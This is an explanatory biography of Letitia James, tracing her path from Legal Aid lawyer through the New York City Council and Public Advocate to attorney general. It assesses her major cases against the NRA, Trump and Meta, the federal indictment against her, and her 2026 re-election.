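# Letitia James: Career from New York City Council and Public Advocate to Attorney General

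## How did Letitia James rise from public defender to citywide office?

Letitia James is the attorney general of New York, the state's elected chief legal officer. She took office in January 2019 as the first Black person to hold the post and the first woman elected to it, and she won a third term in November 2026. Before becoming attorney general, she spent about three decades in New York law and politics, mostly in Brooklyn, where she grew up as one of eight children.

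### Training and first jobs

James graduated in 1981 from Lehman College, part of the City University of New York, with a liberal arts degree and an emphasis on social work. She earned her law degree from Howard University in Washington in 1987 and joined the New York bar in 1989. She told City & State for *The Litigator* (2017) that stories of civil rights lawyers winning in court had drawn her to Howard.

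The order of her early jobs is less clear. According to City & State, she failed to get a job as a prosecutor and instead became a public defender at the Legal Aid Society, a nonprofit that represents defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer. She won a string of cases there for abused women who had struck back. She left, burned out by her own account, to become counsel to Albert Vann, a member of the State Assembly whose Central Brooklyn organization was often at odds with the borough's Democratic establishment. She was also chief of staff to another Brooklyn assemblyman, Roger Green. Some biographies place both Assembly jobs before 1989, but The Brooklyn Rail's *Letitia James Takes Office* (2004) describes her as running Green's office in the summer of 2003, so at least some of her time with him came later. She most likely worked at Legal Aid first, then for Vann, then in the attorney general's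 office and then for Green.

In 1999, James became the first head of the new Brooklyn regional office under Eliot Spitzer, who had just taken over as attorney general. The borough's Democratic delegation had put her name forward. Her official biography from the National Association of Attorneys General credits her with resolving hundreds of consumer complaints there and investigating predatory lenders who targeted first-time homebuyers. She also worked to combat scams against immigrants and helped the office's civil rights lawyers investigate the police department's stop-and-frisk policy.

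### What an attorney general can do

New Yorkers have elected their attorney general since 1847, now to four-year terms with no term limits. The office's lawyers advise the executive branch and defend the state against lawsuits. They also sue in the name of the people of New York, and in these cases the attorney general acts independently of the governor. County district attorneys handle most criminal prosecutions, so the attorney general usually brings civil suits against dishonest businesses.

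A consumer case often starts with one complaint to a regional office about a lender or a shop. Staff first try to settle it with the business. If complaints form a pattern, the office can subpoena documents and testimony, then negotiate a settlement or go to court, where it relies mostly on two statutes.

Only the attorney general can sue under Executive Law 63(12), which dates from 1956. It covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in the conduct of a business, and the definitions are broad. Conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person. Fraud includes deception, concealment and unconscionable contract terms. Courts have not required the state to prove, as an ordinary fraud plaintiff must, that the business intended to deceive or that any customer relied on the falsehood. Illegality can mean a breach of almost any federal, state or local law. A judge can order the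 business to stop, pay restitution and damages, and give up the profits of the wrongdoing.

General Business Law 349, from 1970, bans deceptive practices in any trade or service in the state. The conduct has to concern consumers at large, not just the parties to a private deal, and be misleading in a way that matters. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, tests that by asking whether it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. The attorney general can ask for an injunction and restitution, and a companion section adds civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Since 1980, injured consumers have also been able to sue. They can recover their actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and a judge can triple the damages, up to $1,000, for a willful violation.

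If a lender tells first-time buyers that a mortgage rate is fixed when it will jump after two years, a misled borrower could sue under section 349. The attorney general could use both statutes, and two such borrowers would be enough to make the fraud "repeated." A lender who openly disclosed the same ruinous terms was much harder to sue under section 349, which originally covered only deception. The FAIR Business Practices Act has since widened the section.

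### The City Council

James first ran for the City Council in 2001, in Brooklyn's 35th district, which includes Fort Greene, Clinton Hill and neighboring areas. She campaigned for only five weeks and lost to the Democrat, James E. Davis, 42 percent to 48 percent. On July 23, 2003, a political rival shot and killed Davis inside City Hall. Davis's brother Geoffrey ran on the Democratic line in the election to replace him, and James ran on the line of the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party founded five years earlier.

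She won that November with 77 percent of the vote, according to The Brooklyn Rail. People's World, a left-wing newspaper, reported 76 percent to Davis's 19 and called her the first third-party candidate to win a Council seat since the 1970s. Most biographies date her Council service from January 2004, but the seat was vacant, so she took the oath on November 19, 2003, as Gotham Gazette's *New York City Council Stated Meeting Report* (2003) records.

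Such wins are rare partly because New York lets several parties nominate the same candidate and counts the votes from all their ballot lines together. The Working Families Party normally uses this rule to endorse Democrats, which gives it some influence over them without splitting the left-wing vote. A candidate running only on its line has to beat the Democratic nominee in a city where most registered voters are Democrats.

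James's win is weak evidence that a third party could beat the Democrats at will, though, because she was an unusual outsider. Gay City News' *Gays Cheer Election Wins* described her as a longtime Democratic insider who collected many of the important local party endorsements, even though the Brooklyn party organization officially backed Davis. It also described Davis as vague on policy and unwilling to discuss reports about his past in detail. James had name recognition from 2001 and a campaign fund of about $150,000, the most a Council candidate could spend. She soon rejoined the Democrats and won re-election on their line in 2005 with 88 percent of the vote.

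On the Council, James sponsored the Safe Housing Act of 2007. Under the act, the city identifies its worst-kept apartment buildings each year and presses the owners to repair them. If they do not, the city can do the work and bill them. As chair of the sanitation committee, she also pushed through a recycling package that covered more plastics and added a clothing and textile program.

Her best-known Council work concerned CityTime, a computerized payroll system that Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration promoted as a way to save money. James was among the first officials to question its cost overruns and subcontracts, and she held hearings on it. Federal prosecutors later charged several people with fraud. The NAAG biography says the scheme cost the city over $600 million, while an earlier document from the Office of the NYC Public Advocate said contractors had defrauded the city of "hundreds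 of millions of dollars." The vaguer figure is safer, because $600 million is roughly what the city had paid the main contractor, SAIC, and what Bloomberg demanded back, and the city did end up with a working payroll system. In March 2012 SAIC agreed to pay about $500 million to settle the federal case, most of it to the city. Investigators and reporters also deserve credit for exposing the fraud, and the biography claims only that James "helped uncover" it.

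She also opposed Bloomberg's effort to seek a third term. City voters had twice approved a limit of two terms, and in 2008 the mayor asked the Council to raise it to three without another referendum. James and Bill de Blasio, then a fellow Council member, campaigned against the change. WNYC's *Letitia James*, a list of her appearances on the public radio station, shows that she argued against it on air on October 23. The Council passed the extension that day, 29 to 22, and Bloomberg won a third term the next year.

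### Winning citywide office

In 2013 de Blasio ran for mayor, leaving open his post as Public Advocate, a citywide elected watchdog who takes complaints, introduces bills and monitors city agencies. James led the Democratic primary in September with 36 percent. Citywide primaries then required 40 percent to win outright, so she faced the runner-up, State Senator Daniel Squadron, in a runoff on October 1. Squadron had more money, and the news agency JTA noted that he had the support of Senator Charles Schumer and two former Public Advocates, Mark Green and Betsy Gotbaum. Labor unions and women's groups backed James. She won the runoff with about 59 percent, faced no Republican in November, and became the first African American woman to win citywide office in New York.

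The job she won carries more visibility than power, and its budget is small. The Public Advocate can introduce bills in the Council but cannot vote on them, and is first in line to succeed the mayor if the mayor leaves office. The City Charter, the city's basic law, directs the Public Advocate to look into complaints about city services and report on how agencies handle them. J.C. Polanco, a Republican who ran against James in 2017, proposed giving the office subpoena power, among other changes.

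James did some of her work as Public Advocate through persuasion. The Public Advocate sits on the board of the city's largest pension fund, and James pressed the fund to sell its holdings in gun retailers. In 2016 she asked six banks to stop serving gun manufacturers. One of them, BB&T, refused to drop the gunmaker SIG Sauer.

The annual list of the city's worst landlords also relied on publicity. De Blasio had started it, as CityLand's *NYC Public Advocate Letitia James* notes, and James continued it, naming 100 landlords a year whose buildings persistently broke the housing rules. Two landlord companies that appeared on it in 2015 and 2016 sued for damages and for an order to keep them off future lists, but they lost. In *Hakim v. James* (2019), the Appellate Division, First Department, held that publishing the list fell within the Public Advocate's powers. In December 2017 the Council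 passed her bill for a central public database of landlords without a dissenting vote.

Her best-known law, also from 2017, bars employers in the city from asking job applicants what they earned before. The argument for it is that basing an offer on an applicant's last salary carries over any discrimination in that salary, so a woman underpaid at one job stays underpaid at the next.

James's official biography credits her office with having "passed more legislation than all previous Public Advocates combined." Three people, Green, Gotbaum and de Blasio, had held the post before her, over twenty years. The claim has grown over time. When she was two years into the job, her office said only that she had introduced more legislation than any predecessor. By the 2017 campaign, she was telling interviewers that she had "done more" than all her predecessors combined.

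James may well have passed more legislation than her three predecessors combined, but the published figures do not establish it. In autumn 2017, City Limits (2017) reported that she had been the prime sponsor of 43 pieces of legislation, seven of which had become law. By that count, the claim is true only if her predecessors passed six or fewer among them. That is possible, since none of them treated lawmaking as the center of the job, but neither the biography nor the press profile that repeats the claim gives a figure for them. Her successor, Jumaane Williams, now makes the same claim about himself, but his total of more than 100 bills and resolutions includes his years on the Council.

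### Could a Public Advocate sue?

Litigation set James apart from her predecessors as public advocate. She hired lawyers, recruited volunteers from private firms, and by September 2016 had been a plaintiff in 11 lawsuits, compared with three that de Blasio started in his four years in the job, according to a spokesperson for her office quoted by Gotham Gazette. Most of her suits were against the administration of de Blasio, by then mayor and a political ally.

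The first big lawsuit concerned co-location, which puts two or more schools in one building. Bloomberg's administration had approved dozens of new co-locations before it left office. The Associated Press (2014) reported that de Blasio canceled some and let 36 go ahead, and that James and her fellow plaintiffs told the court he should have rejected them all. They argued that the city had ignored parents and that crowding would take away the rooms where children with special needs had therapy. Fewer than half of the disputed schools were charters, which are publicly funded but privately run, though the press often treated the case as an attack on them. One plaintiff counted 17 charters and 26 ordinary public schools.

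In May 2014 Judge Eileen Rakower dismissed the suit without deciding whether the plans were lawful. As West (2014) explained in the union news outlet LaborPress, state law required the plaintiffs to appeal first to the State Education Commissioner, who had not yet ruled. WNYC's *Judge Dismisses Attempt to Block Co-Locations* (2014) quoted the head of the New York City Charter School Center calling the case a "waste of taxpayer money." James stood by her objections, but the schools had already admitted their students for the fall.

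The second case grew out of the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer put in a chokehold on Staten Island in July 2014. A grand jury declined to indict anyone. Grand jury proceedings are secret, so James asked a court to release the minutes, as did the *New York Post*, the Legal Aid Society, the NAACP and the New York Civil Liberties Union. The trial judge refused in March 2015, finding that none of them had shown the "compelling and particularized" need the law requires.

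On appeal, James lost on a different ground from the other groups. In *Matter of James v Donovan* (2015), the Appellate Division, Second Department held that a Public Advocate had no capacity to bring the case. Capacity is the power to appear before a court, and an office that the Charter creates has only the powers the Charter gives it, expressly or by necessary implication. The judges noted that the Charter does not expressly let the Public Advocate sue, that the office oversees city agencies and not district attorneys or courts, and that it must pass complaints of possible crimes to prosecutors or the city's Department of Investigation. One judge took a wider view of which public bodies the office could oversee. The other groups had capacity but lost because a general public interest in disclosure was not enough. James told CBS News, in *Court*, that she had wanted people to know "what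 happens behind closed doors." *State's Highest Court Denies Release of Eric Garner Grand Jury Testimony* (Rizzi, 2015) reported that in November 2015 the state's highest court declined to hear a further appeal, and the minutes stayed sealed.

James did have precedents on her side. In 1998 an appeals court let Mark Green sue the police commissioner for disciplinary files, reasoning that the right to investigate agencies implied a right to sue for their records. In August 2016 James won two rulings that seemed to build on that decision. One concerned school buses that carried children with disabilities in the summer heat without working air conditioning. City law requires cooling on those buses when the temperature passes 70 degrees, and James had been complaining to the Department of Education since 2014. Schlesinger (2016), in *Matter of James v City of New York*, reasoned that a watchdog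 with a duty to look into a serious health problem could ask a court to help fix it.

The city appealed, and in October 2017 five appellate judges unanimously dismissed the case. In *Matter of James v City of New York* (2017), the Appellate Division, First Department, found that James lacked capacity because her Charter duties did not give her the power to bring such a suit. She also lacked standing, a personal or official stake in the outcome, because the heat on the buses did not interfere with her office's work. Even if she could have sued, the judges would not have ordered the city to penalize the bus companies, because the law leaves that decision to officials' discretion.

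Her other victory concerned software. The Department of Education had spent more than $130 million on a system to track services for pupils with disabilities, and James alleged that it worked so badly that the city had missed out on $356 million in federal Medicaid payments between 2012 and 2014. The Charter gave her at least partial support here, since section 1109 names the Public Advocate among those who may ask a judge for a "summary inquiry," a court-supervised public examination of officials. A trial judge granted one. Oing (2019), in *Matter of James v Fariña*, rejected the city's argument that such inquiries are unconstitutional, but the appeals court still reversed the order, ten weeks after James became attorney general.

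A Public Advocate may therefore sue a city agency for records and apply for a summary inquiry, but has no general right to sue on behalf of New Yorkers. Eric Lane, who ran the commission that designed the office in the 1980s, had said much the same to Gotham Gazette in 2016, while James was celebrating her trial-court wins.

Her strategy can also be measured by results other than final judgments. City & State credited her office with opening certain school leadership meetings to the public and getting more heat into freezing public housing. James also said that agencies conceded when she threatened to sue, and cited elderly tenants who regained rent benefits they had lost without proper notice. Much of this is based on her own account, since disputes that end quietly leave few records.

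Her critics' main complaint in 2017 was about her approach to Mayor de Blasio. Federal and state prosecutors had investigated his fundraising, and James stayed mostly silent about it, according to Gotham Gazette's *James Defends Approach to De Blasio, Outlines Second Term Priorities*. Polanco called her ethical but said that by endorsing de Blasio she enabled his conduct. James answered that she had sued the administration repeatedly and had criticized it for trying to keep the mayor's emails with outside advisers private. She added that with a like-minded mayor, she got more done in one-on-one conversation. Both views have some merit, since she fought him hard over services for children and the elderly but said much less about his ethics.

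James won a second term as public advocate in November 2017 with 73.8 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Letitia James*. She served one year of it before becoming attorney general, an office she won in November 2018. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law expressly authorizes the attorney general to sue, so the office does not have to rely on an implied power.

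## How did she become attorney general, and has she used the office fairly?

The attorney general's office came open on May 7, 2018, when Eric Schneiderman, a Democrat, resigned hours after *The New Yorker* published accounts from several women who said he had physically abused them. Schneiderman contested the allegations. Barbara Underwood, the state's solicitor general, took over his duties, and two weeks later the State Legislature appointed her to finish the term, making her the first woman to serve as attorney general. She chose not to run, and James became the first woman elected to the job.

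James had been planning to run for mayor in 2021, but she entered the attorney general's race in May, and the state Democratic convention nominated her. Governor Andrew Cuomo and several large unions endorsed her. Three Democrats collected enough signatures to face her in the September primary: Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor who had run against Cuomo in 2014; Sean Patrick Maloney, a congressman; and Leecia Eve, a former adviser to Hillary Clinton. One poll in the final days had Teachout, James and Maloney within two points of one another.

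The result was less close. James won 40.3 percent of the votes cast for a candidate, Teachout 31.0, Maloney 25.1 and Eve 3.5. Some tables list James at 38.5 percent because they include about 70,700 ballots that named none of the four, most of them blank. In November she beat the Republican, Keith Wofford, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, by about 62 percent to 35.

On October 29, 2021, James announced a run for governor against Kathy Hochul, who had succeeded Cuomo that August. She trailed Hochul badly in the polls and withdrew on December 9 to seek re-election as attorney general. The Democrats who had been running to replace her dropped out. In November 2022 she beat Michael Henry, a Republican lawyer from Queens, by 54.6 percent to 45.3. Her margin of victory fell from 27 points in 2018 to 9. She was the only statewide incumbent that year who refused to debate an opponent.

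### The National Rifle Association

In August 2020 James sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights group. The NRA was a New York nonprofit, and the state's attorney general oversees how nonprofits spend their money. James alleged that the NRA's leaders had diverted millions of dollars to themselves and their associates, and she asked the court to dissolve the organization.

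In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen refused to consider dissolving the NRA, reasoning that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt its own members and donors and that narrower remedies could protect them. He let the rest of the case go ahead. In February 2024 a jury found that the NRA had mismanaged charitable funds by failing to stop its executives from spending them on lavish personal trips and no-show contracts. The jury held Wayne LaPierre, who had run the group for three decades, liable for $4.3 million and Wilson Phillips, the NRA's former finance chief, for $2 million, both payable to the NRA, not to the state. Cohen later barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor.

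James was right about the misspending, but she went much too far in trying to close the NRA. Closing it would have punished the members whose money its executives took. Her attempt also gave the NRA its best argument that she was targeting it for its politics, since she had called it a "terrorist organization" while running for office in 2018.

### Nursing homes and Governor Cuomo

James's two best-known investigations of her own party led to published reports. Neither began as a lawsuit.

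In March 2020, James's office began investigating neglect of nursing home residents during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by mid-November it had received 953 complaints from families. Her staff compared the deaths that a sample of homes reported to them with those the same homes had reported to the state Department of Health. On January 28, 2021, they concluded that the department's public figures might have undercounted deaths by as much as 50 percent. Much of the gap arose because the department's nursing home total left out residents who fell ill in a home but died in a hospital. The comparison relied on the homes' own records, and James's staff did not review the medical cause of each death. However, the department disclosed thousands of additional deaths the same day, which largely confirmed the undercount. James said she was still investigating 20 homes.

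The undercount embarrassed Cuomo, who had been her ally against President Donald Trump for two years, and some people in Albany called the report her declaration of independence. After several women accused Cuomo of sexual harassment, James appointed outside lawyers to investigate. In a second report, on August 3, 2021, they concluded that he had harassed 11 women, in some cases through "unwelcome and nonconsensual touching." Cuomo denied touching anyone inappropriately, but the report led to his resignation that month.

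No court has ruled on the report as a whole. Several district attorneys called the women credible but declined to bring charges, and the Albany County prosecutor dropped the one criminal case that the local sheriff had filed. In January 2024 the federal Justice Department, after its own inquiry, also concluded that Cuomo had sexually harassed state employees.

Cuomo accused James of acting out of ambition, and her run for governor less than three months after the report made that easier to believe. The timing was poor, but it is weak evidence that the findings were wrong, because the outside lawyers did the investigating and federal officials with no stake in her career reached a similar conclusion.

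### The Trump fraud case

James opened her civil investigation of Trump's company in March 2019, a month after his former lawyer Michael Cohen told Congress that Trump inflated his assets when it suited him. In September 2022 she sued Trump, three of his children, two executives and ten related companies under Executive Law 63(12). A court later dismissed the claims against his daughter Ivanka because the deadline for suing her had passed.

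James alleged that Trump overstated the value of his properties in the annual statements of net worth he gave to banks, so that lenders would charge him less. The statements listed his Trump Tower apartment at 30,000 square feet, nearly three times its actual size of about 11,000. They valued a golf course in Scotland at $435 million in 2014 on the apparent assumption that he could build 2,500 homes there, though officials had approved fewer than 1,500. Trump answered that the banks had made their own valuations, got their money back and had no complaint. But under section 63(12), James did not have to prove that the banks had been fooled or had lost money.

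Justice Arthur Engoron ruled in September 2023 that Trump and his company had committed fraud, then held a trial on the remaining claims and the penalty. On February 16, 2024, he ordered the defendants to give up about $364 million, of which Trump and his companies owed about $355 million. The sum represented the interest they had saved on the loans and their profits from deals the loans helped finance. He also barred Trump from running a New York company for three years. Interest later pushed the debt above $500 million, which is why published figures for the penalty vary.

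On August 21, 2025, an appeals court upheld the finding of liability but threw out the entire financial penalty as an excessive fine under the US Constitution. Only two of the five judges agreed that James had proved fraud. Two others wanted a new trial but joined the order so that the case could move on to the Court of Appeals. The fifth, Justice David Friedman, would have dismissed the suit.

Both sides appealed there, and the case was still pending on October 31, 2026, according to *Donald Trump looms over New York attorney general's race* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026), which called the result "a mixed bag for James." Trump has also attacked the evidence. Cohen, a key witness at the trial, has since said he felt "pressured" to testify, and Law360's *NY AG Must Preserve Cohen Docs In Trump's Civil Fraud Case* reported that the trial judge ordered the state to keep notes of its lawyers'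 private meetings with him. The order preserves evidence for a possible challenge but makes no finding of wrongdoing.

### Did her campaign remarks taint the cases?

The charge that James politicized the office rests mainly on her remarks about Trump during her 2018 campaign. She called him an "illegitimate president" and an "embarrassment" and promised to go after him. Trump argued that she had picked her target before she had any evidence. James replied that she had made the remarks as a candidate, that "the politics stop at my door," and that she followed the evidence in office.

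Judges have mostly sided with her. Trump sued her in federal court in December 2021, alleging that she was investigating him out of political animus and violating his civil rights. Judge Brenda Sannes dismissed the suit the following May, finding that he had not shown that James was acting in bad faith. The same month, a state appeals court upheld her subpoenas to Trump and two of his children, noting that she had a sound basis for investigating and that the Trumps had not identified a similar company she had left alone. The NRA made much the same argument in a countersuit, citing her 2018 statements. Cohen, the judge in that case, rejected it in June 2022 because the record did not support it.

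The main exception is Friedman, who wrote in his 2025 opinion that James's real goal was to derail Trump's political career. Two of his colleagues disagreed and found that she had acted within her powers and in the public interest.

These rulings settle less than her defenders sometimes suggest. A defendant who claims selective enforcement usually has to show that officials ignored similar conduct by others, which is hard without access to the officials' files. Courts can therefore find a case lawful even if the official who brought it had a political reason to investigate. James would have a stronger claim to impartiality if she had never mentioned Trump's businesses while campaigning. But her reports on Cuomo hurt a Democratic governor who had endorsed her, which is hard to explain if she used the office only against the other party. The fairest reading is that her cases rested on real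 evidence and her rhetoric made them look worse than they were. In the NRA and Trump cases, judges also found that the remedy she sought or the trial court imposed went too far.

### The federal case against her

In April 2025 Bill Pulte, Trump's appointee to run the federal housing finance regulator, referred James to the Justice Department over her mortgage records. She called the allegations baseless retaliation. Prosecutors in Virginia reportedly found too little evidence to charge her, and their chief, US Attorney Erik Siebert, resigned in September under pressure from the administration. Lindsey Halligan, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, replaced him as interim US attorney.

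On October 9 a federal grand jury indicted James for bank fraud and for making false statements to a financial institution. The indictment alleged that, to get better loan terms, she had misrepresented how she would use a house she bought in Norfolk, Virginia, in 2020. She pleaded not guilty on October 24.

Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismissed the case on November 24 because Halligan had no lawful authority to bring it. Under federal law, the US attorney general can fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days. Currie ruled that the 120 days had started with Siebert's appointment in January and run out in May, so the administration could not restart them by appointing Halligan in September. Halligan was the only prosecutor who had signed the indictment, so her invalid appointment made the indictment invalid too.

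Currie's ruling left open whether James had committed fraud and whether, as James claimed, the prosecution was vindictive. The case never went to trial. Because Currie dismissed the charges "without prejudice," the Justice Department was free to try again. It did so twice, and grand juries in Norfolk and Alexandria refused to indict James on December 4 and December 11. A grand jury hears mainly from prosecutors and needs only probable cause, much less than a conviction requires, so the two refusals suggest a weak case, though they are not an acquittal.

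The department also appealed Currie's ruling, along with her dismissal of a separate case against James Comey, the former FBI director. A federal appeals court in Richmond scheduled the argument for September 15, 2026, according to *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump* (Goudsward, 2026). Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* described the panel as divided along partisan lines, with two of the three judges appearing to agree that the improper appointment doomed both cases. The appeal appeared to still be pending in early December 2026.

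In a separate federal inquiry, John Sarcone, the acting US attorney in northern New York, subpoenaed records in 2025 about James's cases against Trump and the NRA. Sarcone had sought the Republican nomination to run against her in 2022. A federal judge blocked the subpoenas in January 2026 because Sarcone, too, was serving unlawfully. An appeals court agreed in August, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*. Hausmann (2026), in *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James* for the voting-rights news site Democracy Docket, concluded that Sarcone's investigations could not go forward.

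### The 2026 election

Saritha Komatireddy, the Republican who challenged James in 2026, made James's use of the office her main issue. She had worked as a federal prosecutor in Brooklyn under Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden, and as chief of staff at the Drug Enforcement Administration under Biden. Trump endorsed her. She told Gothamist that people were tired of officials "using the office for their own personal benefit," and she called James "obsessed with national politics." She promised to focus on crime and fraud.

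James made her fights with Trump a central part of her campaign. By the end of October 2026 she had sued his administration more than 80 times, by Campbell and Wuthmann's count, often leading a coalition of state attorneys general. The suits challenged federal policy on issues such as immigration enforcement, Medicaid funding and housing grants. James said they showed she would take on powerful people whose interests clashed with New Yorkers', and that voters thanked her for it.

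The number of suits is weak evidence of bias on its own. The attorney general is the official who sues to recover money that Washington withholds from New York, and Republican attorneys general sued the Biden administration just as routinely. A better test would be how many of the suits had merit.

Komatireddy's alternative also had problems. James pointed out that New York already has 62 district attorneys to prosecute street crime and suggested that Komatireddy run against one of them. Steven Wasserman, a defense lawyer who teaches at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, told Gothamist that prosecuting such crime takes local knowledge and that the plan was "not a great idea." Ben Max of New York Law School thought the plan was partly workable, since an attorney general can pursue organized crime that crosses county lines and take cases referred by the governor and state agencies.

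The candidates debated once, on October 8, and Komatireddy's sharp attacks on James spread online. Komatireddy raised about $500,000 in the next 11 days, compared with about $700,000 in the three months before the debate. A poll for her campaign put her six points behind, but an independent Siena College poll a week later had James ahead by 15.

James won on November 3 by about 20 points, more than twice her 2022 margin. *Saritha Komatireddy concedes defeat in New York attorney general race* (Mullick, 2026) reported a result of 60.2 percent to 39.8 percent with 86 percent of votes counted, and a fuller count of about 6.07 million votes barely changed it. The accusation that she had politicized the office did not keep James from winning, but the result is poor evidence of whether the accusation was fair, since several other Republicans whom Trump had backed also lost that day.

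## What has her office done about consumer protection and technology companies?

Consumer cases have brought in the largest sums of James's time as attorney general. In March 2025 she announced the FAIR Business Practices Act, a bill to widen General Business Law 349, the state's ban on deceptive business practices. The Legislature passed it in June, Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, and it took effect on February 17, 2026.

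### What the FAIR Business Practices Act added

The act extended section 349 to unfair and abusive practices. New York General Business Law's *§ 349. Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Injury to people other than consumers counts too, so the law can protect a small business that a larger one has mistreated.

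A business acts abusively if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product or service. It also acts abusively if it takes unreasonable advantage of people who do not understand the risks or costs, cannot protect their own interests, or reasonably rely on the business to act for them.

A mortgage servicer, the company that collects a homeowner's monthly payments, might openly charge customers $50 to correct its own errors in their accounts. The old section 349 would not have covered this fee, because nobody is deceived. Under the new version, James could argue that the fee is unfair because it does homeowners no good and they can't prevent the errors. They also can't easily leave, since the lender picks the servicer and switching requires refinancing.

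The homeowner could not sue on that ground because only the attorney general can enforce the bans on unfair and abusive practices. Private suits are still limited to deception. The original bill would have let consumers sue over all three, according to Inside Class Actions (2025). Dropping that right spared businesses many private suits, but it also means that the effect of the new bans will depend on the attorney general's budget and priorities.

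The act also lets the attorney general sue under section 349 without showing that a practice affected consumers at large, so she can now use the law in a dispute between two businesses.

James promoted the act as a response to the federal government, which she said was "abandoning working people" in a statement quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. She named predatory lenders, debt collectors and mortgage servicers as targets. But section 349 still gives a business a complete defense if its conduct complies with federal rules as federal agencies and courts interpret them. A federal agency that loosens its rules could therefore narrow what New York can punish. The act also overlaps with Executive Law 63(12), which already covered unconscionable contract terms.

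*Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) advised companies to review their pricing, automatic renewals and use of algorithms. James was already looking at Instacart's pricing. In December 2025 an investigation by Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative found that the grocery-delivery company was showing shoppers different prices for the same product in the same store, in some cases 23 percent apart. Instacart ended the price tests that month, and in January James demanded information about them. She cited a new state law that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The tests ended before another state law, the FAIR Business Practices Act, took effect. Instacart also said they did not use personal data. If that is true, the disclosure law would not apply, and a case over the tests would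 probably have to rest on a claim of deception.

### Opioids, driver pay and stolen data

James inherited a suit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and in March 2019 she expanded it to cover Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, as well as other manufacturers and distributors. She alleged that the manufacturers had played down the risk of addiction and that the distributors had ignored suspicious orders. Her claims included fraud and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state sue over conduct that endangers public health or safety.

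Most of the defendants settled. Three distributors agreed in July 2021 to pay New York up to $1.1 billion. The drugmaker Teva went to trial, and that December a jury on Long Island found it liable for public nuisance. Teva later agreed to pay up to $523 million. James's office says it has secured more than $3 billion from opioid companies, most of it for treatment and prevention. The verdict matters beyond the money because courts in some other states have refused to apply public nuisance law to the sale of legal drugs.

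James alleged that between 2014 and 2017 Uber deducted from drivers' earnings sales tax and other fees that passengers should have paid, and misled drivers about the deductions. She made similar allegations against Lyft, and accused both companies of denying drivers the paid sick leave they were owed. In November 2023 Uber agreed to pay $290 million and Lyft $38 million. The companies also promised drivers sick pay and, outside New York City, at least $26 an hour.

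That hourly minimum applies only from the moment a driver accepts a trip until the trip ends, so it does not cover time spent waiting for a passenger. The settlement also left open whether drivers are employees, a status that would have given them broader rights. Still, drivers got back money that few of them could have recovered alone.

Data breach settlements bring in smaller sums. The SHIELD Act, a 2019 state law, requires businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information to protect it with reasonable safeguards and to notify people after a breach. In November 2024, two car insurers settled with James and the state's Department of Financial Services, with GEICO agreeing to pay $9.75 million and Travelers $1.55 million. Hackers had used the companies' price-quoting tools to collect the driver's license numbers of about 120,000 New Yorkers, then used some of the numbers to file false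 unemployment claims. James had to show only that the companies' safeguards were inadequate, not how much each victim had lost.

### Two defeats over mergers

James has done worse in antitrust cases against large technology and telecommunications companies. In June 2019 she and California's attorney general led a group of states that sued to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint for $26 billion. Federal law bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the states argued that going from four national wireless carriers to three would raise prices. Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies in February 2020, and James did not appeal. Marrero thought Sprint was too weak to compete for much longer and expected Dish, a satellite-television company, to become a new fourth carrier.

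Marrero's prediction about Dish was wrong. In 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its wireless spectrum and gave up on running a full network of its own. That makes the states' case look stronger, though it does not prove that prices are higher than they would have been if a failing Sprint had stayed independent.

The second defeat was over Facebook. In December 2020 James led 48 attorneys general in a suit alleging that the company, now called Meta, had kept an illegal monopoly by buying rivals, including Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in June 2021 because the states had waited too long to sue under laches, a doctrine that lets a court reject a claim when the plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

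James was not responsible for most of the delay, since she took office more than four years after the WhatsApp purchase. The states might well have lost anyway. Boasberg did not dismiss the Federal Trade Commission's parallel suit for delay, but after a trial he ruled in November 2025 that the commission had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly.

### The Meta settlement

James did much better against Meta over harm to children. In November 2021 she announced that she was investigating how the company kept young people on Instagram, in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2021), a local blog. Reports had just revealed internal Meta research linking Instagram to depression and eating disorders in young people. In October 2023 New York and 32 other states sued Meta in federal court in California. They alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use, misled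 the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of federal privacy law.

The trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. New York is one of the 47 states in the deal.

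Becker's Behavioral Health lists New York's share of the Meta settlement as at least $819.4 million over ten years and at most $1.16 billion. The national total is between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. The final amounts depend largely on whether other social media companies accept similar safety terms and payments. Some news reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave a national figure of $18 billion, but the states' shares do not add up to that much. WSHU's *CT, NY join landmark $17.1 billion Meta settlement over online child safety* (2026) reported that the money would support mental health care and crisis intervention.

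Meta must also change how Facebook and Instagram work for users under 18. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms:

- a default limit of two hours a day, and a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
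- no display of like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters
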